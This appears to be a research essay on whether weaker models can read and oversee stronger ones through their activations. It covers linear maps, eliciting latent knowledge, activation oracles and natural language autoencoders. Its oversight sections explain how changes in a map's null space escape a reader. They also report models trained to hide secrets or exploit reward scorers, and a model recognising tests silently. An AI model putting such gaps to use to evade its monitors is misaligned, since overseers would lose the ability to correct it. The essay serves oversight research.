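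The two cases also differ in the score for the easier direction, which must be close to its limit for one representation to be nested in the other. A forward score of about 50% could be that close only if another monkey's neurons, or a larger sample of neurons, would predict the responses little better. Otherwise the neurons' responses are not nested in the network either, and each contains something that cannot be linearly predicted from the other.

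### When decoding is not enough

A high large-to-small score can also give too strong an impression of what the larger network represents. Kutluozen and colleagues make this point about linear probes for known factors, such as object positions. They call a network a linear world model of these factors if its activations are an affine function of the factors plus a comparatively small remainder. This is a much stronger condition than linear decodability, because the factors must also account for most of the variance in the activations.

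In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation with two hidden numbers, training without weight decay left the numbers perfectly decodable, but the R² for predicting the whole layer from them fell from 0.99 to 0.78. The researchers suggest that weight decay raises this R² because it discourages the large output weights needed to read a number from a low-variance direction.

They propose three tests. One predicts the activations from the factors and compares the score with its ceiling. Another checks whether the leading principal components are linear functions of the factors. The last fits a probe on images in one visual style and tests it on images in another, where a probe that depends on details of the first style should fail. In the simulation, an untrained network did poorly on inputs outside the training range at small and moderate widths, but caught up at large ones.

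In six pretrained vision transformers, the tests showed more structure than random features would produce, but much less than a linear world model requires. In DINOv3-B/16, the structure that stayed the same across styles was mostly in the first 32 to 64 principal components.

The same distinction applies when a smaller network's activations replace the known factors. A large-to-small score near 1 shows that the smaller network's units are linearly recoverable, but not that they are central to how the larger network represents its inputs or that training made them recoverable.

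Low scores on Kutluozen and colleagues' tests are also ambiguous. The tests are linear, so a network that faithfully represents a factor along a curve can still score low. In the earlier pair (X, 0) and (X, M(X² − 1)), the small-to-large score is low even though X determines everything in the larger network. The part of the larger representation that can't be predicted linearly from the smaller one can still be a nonlinear function of what the smaller network represents.

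### Different late layers in small and large Pythia models

Evidence from Pythia suggests that small and large language models can also differ in how their late layers relate to the output. An early version of Xu's paper, *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, examined seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three models from other families. It tested whether the distances between inputs in a layer more closely follow the directions that the unembedding uses than equally large random sets of directions.

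They did in intermediate layers, with peak z-scores of 9 to 24. In late layers, models with at least 2,048 dimensions kept this organisation, but models with at most 1,024 gradually lost it during training, even while their loss was still improving.

Xu traces the loss of alignment to a few dominant, high-variance directions that moved away from the directions the unembedding uses. When he removed the dominant directions, the alignment returned, so the small models had kept the structure useful for prediction, but these directions had masked it.

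This matters for Yenugula's comparison because Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B fall on opposite sides of this divide. Suppose the dominant directions carry 60% of the variance in one of the smaller model's late layers. If the larger model predicts these directions perfectly but misses a quarter of the remaining variance, the large-to-small R² is still 0.9. If it predicts everything except these directions, R² is only 0.4, even though it may recover all the structure that the unembedding uses.

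The rewritten paper covers only the final hidden state and omits the late-layer result, so that result needs independent confirmation. The result also can't separate the effect of width from that of parameter count, since both rise together across the divide. Researchers could still score the dominant directions separately from the directions that the unembedding reads. This would show whether a late-layer asymmetry involves the part of the representation that the model uses to choose its next token.

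## What can a weak system read in a strong one?

A weak model can read a strong one only if a map turns the strong model's activations into something the weak model can use. The simplest option is to predict the weak model's activations from the strong model's. Researchers expect this large-to-small prediction to fit better than the reverse. A good fit means that the strong model's activations contain the distinctions the weak model makes. It is weak evidence about how much the strong model represents that the weak model does not, because that depends on how well small-to-large prediction fits.

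### How much reaches the reader

As before, let L be the strong model's activations, S the reader's, and B the fitted large-to-small map. The reader receives LB. The amount of the strong model that reaches it is the share of L's variance that a linear map can recover from LB, not R²(L→S).

In a nested pair without noise, LB equals S, so this share is the small-to-large score. In the earlier example, a network with ten features is nested in one with a thousand features of equal variance. The smaller network can read all ten of its features in the larger one, but they account for only 1% of the larger network's variance.

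If the fit is imperfect, LB can carry more of L than S does, and the round trip from large to small and back gives a better estimate. In *VERS*, round trips through Qwen3-1.7B lost 42% of the 8B model's variance and 31% of 30B-A3B's before the 1.7B model interpreted anything.

### A map from 2,048 to 1,024 dimensions

A linear map from Pythia 1.4B's representations to Pythia 410M's is a matrix B with 2,048 rows and 1,024 columns, so its rank is at most 1,024. The vectors v for which vB = 0 form its null space, whose dimension is 2,048 minus the rank and therefore at least 1,024.

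If x is an activation vector of the larger model and v lies in the null space, then

(x + v)B = xB + vB = xB.

The reader receives the same vector before and after the change, however large v is. A more sophisticated reader can't detect the change either, because it also computes everything from xB. The larger model's next layer applies its own weights, W, and vW is generally not zero, so the larger model can behave differently while the reading stays the same.

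None of this depends on how well the map fits. Even if R²(L→S) is exactly 1, the null space has at least 1,024 dimensions. When B has full rank, on average half the squared length of a change in a random direction lies in the null space.

On ordinary inputs, the reader may still be able to predict a feature in the null space if that feature correlates with features outside the null space. The prediction fails on inputs where the correlation does not hold.

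The loss can be avoided, because a language model takes a sequence of vectors as input. A researcher could split the 2,048 numbers across two positions of the reader's input, 1,024 at each, and lose nothing. But such vectors never occur in the reader's normal processing, so it would need training to use them.

### Why variance is a poor guide to what the reader misses

The round-trip score weights each lost direction by its variance, which can be tiny even for a feature that determines what the model does. Suppose a feature is 1 for one input in 10,000 and 0 for all others, so its variance is about 0.0001. If the rest of the activations have a total variance of 100, a map that loses only this feature loses about a millionth of the total variance and has a round-trip score of 0.999999. But the feature could still determine whether the model deletes a file if a later layer multiplies it by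 a large weight.

The earlier example with variances of 90, 9 and 1 and Xu's tests on the unembedding point the same way.

Researchers can test for this by inserting the round-trip activations into the strong model. Chen and colleagues did this and measured the average loss on ordinary text, but that average would also miss a feature that matters for only one input in 10,000. The test therefore needs inputs chosen for how serious an error on them would be.

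### Eliciting latent knowledge

Human overseers face a similar problem when a system's concepts don't match their own. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary security system that protects a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose forecast video looks good to people.

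Some actions might tamper with the camera so that it shows the diamond in place after a thief has taken it. The predictor has to represent the tampering in some form to forecast that video correctly. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a reporter, an additional component that reads the predictor's internal state and truthfully answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter fit those answers equally well. A direct translator looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and expresses it in human concepts. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers unless tampering fools the person. If the training answers include human mistakes, the simulator fits them better because it reproduces the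 mistakes.

A linear example shows how training can determine which one we get. Suppose the strong model has one unit, a, for whether the camera shows the diamond, and another, c, for whether the diamond is there. Each is 1 for yes and −1 for no. If the two agree in every labelled case, then for any w, a map with weight w on a and 1 − w on c fits the labels perfectly. Ridge regression with a very small penalty gives each a weight of about ½.

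If the strong model represents a on a scale three times as large, then under the same regression 0.9 of the reading comes from a and 0.1 from c. When the camera shows the diamond but a thief has taken it, the reading is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, close to the value for a safe diamond. The labels fit both units equally well, so the reading follows the camera only because a, the camera unit, has the larger variance.

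Fitting the map to a weaker model's activations can make the problem worse. The target, S, is the weaker model's representation of the same input. If the camera fools the weaker model, S equals a in the tampered cases too. Regression on data that includes these cases puts all the weight on a and none on c. The large-to-small R² is then 1 because the map reproduces the weaker model's mistakes, much as a human simulator would.

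The small-to-large score may not reveal the problem either. If a and c have equal variance and agree on 99.5% of inputs, their correlation is 0.99. The reader, which represents only a, then predicts the strong model with an R² of 0.99, even though it is wrong whenever a and c differ.

The direct translator may also be hard to express. A predictor might represent what is at each point in space, and the translator would have to search those points to find the diamond. ARC, the research organisation behind the report, says the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues think a deep mismatch, such as a system that reasons only about atoms, is useful as an example but unlikely. They worry most about messy mismatches that can't be described cleanly in human concepts.

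One of their proposals is to prefer simple reporters, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. This could fail for a very large predictor, because the complexity of simulating a person stays fixed as the predictor grows, while translation may become more and more complicated until the simulator is simpler. They look for failures that could happen, without claiming that each one is likely.

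Nesting would help with part of this problem, because a linear map would then be enough to translate the concepts the weak system already has. But the map would recover those concepts as the weak system applies them, errors included.

### Models trained to read activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers take activations from the subject model, rescale them, and inject them at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, before a question such as "What is the secret word?" The oracle learns from examples with known answers and from predicting the text before or after the point an activation came from.

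Anthropic tested oracles on four auditing tasks, such as finding a secret word that a model hints at but never states. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the four. The audited models had received extra training to keep secrets or behave badly, and the oracles had not been trained on activations from these altered versions.

The oracle typically starts as a copy of the model it reads. Even so, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in the activations from the oracle's ability to put it into words. Anthropic also warns that an oracle might report its own inferences as the model's. For example, the model might represent several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish, and the oracle might draw that conclusion itself. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that oracles often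 answer even when their confidence is low.

Natural language autoencoders describe activations without being given a question. A verbaliser turns one activation vector into a short text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained both to make the reconstructed vector match the original. Both started as copies of the model being studied and first learned from written summaries of texts, after which the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. These scores compare one model's activations with reconstructions of the same activations, so they don't measure predictability between larger and smaller models in either direction.

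Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They read explanations at 50 random tokens per transcript. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one explanation that referred to a test, and in 7 of those 10 the model's own text never mentioned that it might be a test. Two internal coding sessions (4%) also had such an explanation, and both were about designing evaluations.

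They also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the model that scores its answers. Automated auditors with access to the explanations could identify this as the root cause of its habits without seeing any training data. Explanations from a later layer mentioned some of these habits but not their cause.

The explanations contain many false details, although their broad themes are more reliable. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstructing an activation well from a text shows only that the text is enough to identify it. A catalogue number identifies a book without describing it, and a wrong description could also identify the right activation.

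There is also evidence that reconstruction is a poor guide to usefulness. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders to read Qwen3-8B, initializing them from the same model. Early training improved results on every evaluation. Later, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less helpful for identifying when a book was written and how the model had reached a mathematical answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that reduce reconstruction error more may have displaced details an auditor needs.

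Scores based on squared error have a further gap, which Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Such a score treats two explanations as equally good if they imply the same average activation, even if they imply different ranges of possible activations. In the earlier example where c distinguishes two types of question, knowing that a sentence is a question shows that c is √2 or −√2. The best single guess is still 0, so this knowledge does not improve the score.

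### Readers smaller than their subjects

Most of these results come from a model that reads its own representations or those of a close relative. A copy has the same width and concepts as the model it reads, so its success is weak evidence about what a weaker model could read.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tested smaller readers. For each subject, it trained a nonlinear adapter that turns a single activation vector into a series of input vectors for the reader. The reader answered questions about the text that produced the activation without seeing that text. The main score, ROUGE-L, measures, from 0 to 1, how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

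Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.286 when it read its own activations. Qwen3 models reading Llama's activations scored 0.239 with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.274 with 4 billion, 0.283 with 8 billion and 0.296 with 14 billion. A reader half Llama's size therefore scored only slightly lower than Llama itself. The trained reader did much worse on factual questions without the activations, so its answers didn't come from the questions alone.

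Larger subjects weren't consistently harder to read. The 4-billion-parameter reader, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.269 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.299 on Yi-1.5-34B. But Qwen3-4B is newer than Yi-1.5-34B, so having fewer parameters doesn't necessarily make it the weaker model.

The absolute quality of the answers was low. Two language models judged a sample of answers whose scores on factual questions match those of Qwen3-4B reading its own representations. They rated 64–70% of the factual answers at least partly right about the topic, but only 24–30% at least partly right about the details.

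More importantly, the questions were about texts of at most 64 tokens, which the small reader could have understood if given them directly. The experiment shows that a smaller model can recover information from a larger one when both represent it, but it doesn't test whether the smaller model can recover anything that only the larger one represents.

*VERS* comes closer to such a test. It used linear maps to apply an autoencoder trained on Qwen3-1.7B to larger models of the same family, without changing the autoencoder.

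| Fraction of variance recovered | 1.7B (itself) | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps only, there and back | – | 0.584 | 0.686 |
| Maps and text explanation | 0.632 | 0.334 | 0.386 |

The maps alone account for a larger loss (0.416 and 0.314) than the text step adds (0.250 and 0.300), although *VERS* attributes most of the loss to the text step.

The study then checked whether the explanations contained anything specific to the larger model. At about 964 paragraph breaks, the two models had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. If the explanations captured this difference, the larger model's explanation should have suggested more doubt wherever that model was more likely to express doubt. The rank correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for 30B-A3B, so the explanations mostly described the shared text.

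This is the clearest available result on a weaker system reading a stronger one. It covers only one behaviour, and the weaker system was not trained on the larger models, so a better-trained one might read more.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports work by Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could use explanations from another model's verbaliser. The swap reduced performance by as much as undoing roughly 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Anurin also found that the released autoencoders largely summarise their input, which could explain why the explanations carry over between models.

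| Study | Reader | Subject | Smaller reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Typically a copy of the subject | Four models, including Llama-3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5 | No |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Copy of the subject | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | No |
| Bazzani and Mossing | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | No |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | Qwen3-0.6B and 4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes |
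| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-12B and Yi-1.5-34B | Yes |
| *VERS* | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3 8B and 30B-A3B | Yes |

### Can oversight start from shared concepts?

The optimistic argument is that an overseer doesn't need to understand everything in a strong model. A few concepts, such as deception or tampering, may be enough for a warning if the model represents them in a form the overseer can read. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues point out in their diamond example that people who learn the video is false can reject a plan without knowing how the tampering works. Probes from small models that still work on larger ones give this argument some support.

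The pessimistic argument is that the features only the strong model has are the ones that most need reading, because they let it do things the weak system can't, and a dangerous plan may depend on them. Choosing the plan that looks best to the weak system makes the problem worse. Suppose one plan in 1,000 does harm that the weak system can't detect, and that such plans look better to it than any safe plan. A plan chosen at random has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, but the best-looking of 10,000 is almost certain to be harmful.

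The disagreement is largely about whether a strong model's harmful plans affect the concepts it shares with weaker models. A strong model might design an attack using a method that no weaker model understands, but still represent that its users would object, which is a concept weaker models also have. A monitor for that concept could catch the plan. If the model pursues the plan without representing any objection, the shared concepts may all look normal.

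Overseers can try to narrow the gap by inspecting the residual, the part of the strong model's activations that the round trip fails to recover. They can flag inputs with unusually large residuals for closer study, even if the reader can't describe what the residuals contain. Anthropic suggests using activation oracles on the parts of activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried something similar by subtracting a model's original activations from those of a version trained to conceal a word. Explanations of the difference revealed the word for most of the altered models. The two models in each pair had the same width and differed only by some extra training. Between a small and a large model, the residual also contains all the harmless features that only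 the larger model represents, and a rare low-variance feature may not stand out among them.

Training the reader further can remove the null space and teach the reader new distinctions. But if it learns most of what the strong model represents, it may no longer be the simpler, better understood system the overseer wanted to rely on. The alternative is to train the strong model to be readable. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a test in which 44% of a reader's claims were true for a model trained this way, compared with 6% for a control. The test used one training run for each, and the reader was a 0.5-billion-parameter language model.

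Tests on behaviour don't depend on the reader's concepts. A researcher can change the strong model's activations along the null space and see whether its output changes. If it does, the reader is missing something that affects the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an explanation in a related way. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation of a rhyme that Opus 4.6 was planning and turned the edit into a change in activations. About half the time, this made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead. Such tests cover only the situations that researchers try, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

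The most direct way to correct the weaker model's mistakes is to use labels that don't come from it. A probe trained on the strong model's own activations can use all 2,048 dimensions, and its labels can come from inspecting the vault later. In the camera example, a few tampered cases with true labels would move the weight from a to c. The probe still has to generalise from cases where someone can establish the truth to cases where nobody can, and in those cases it may turn out to be either a translator or a simulator.
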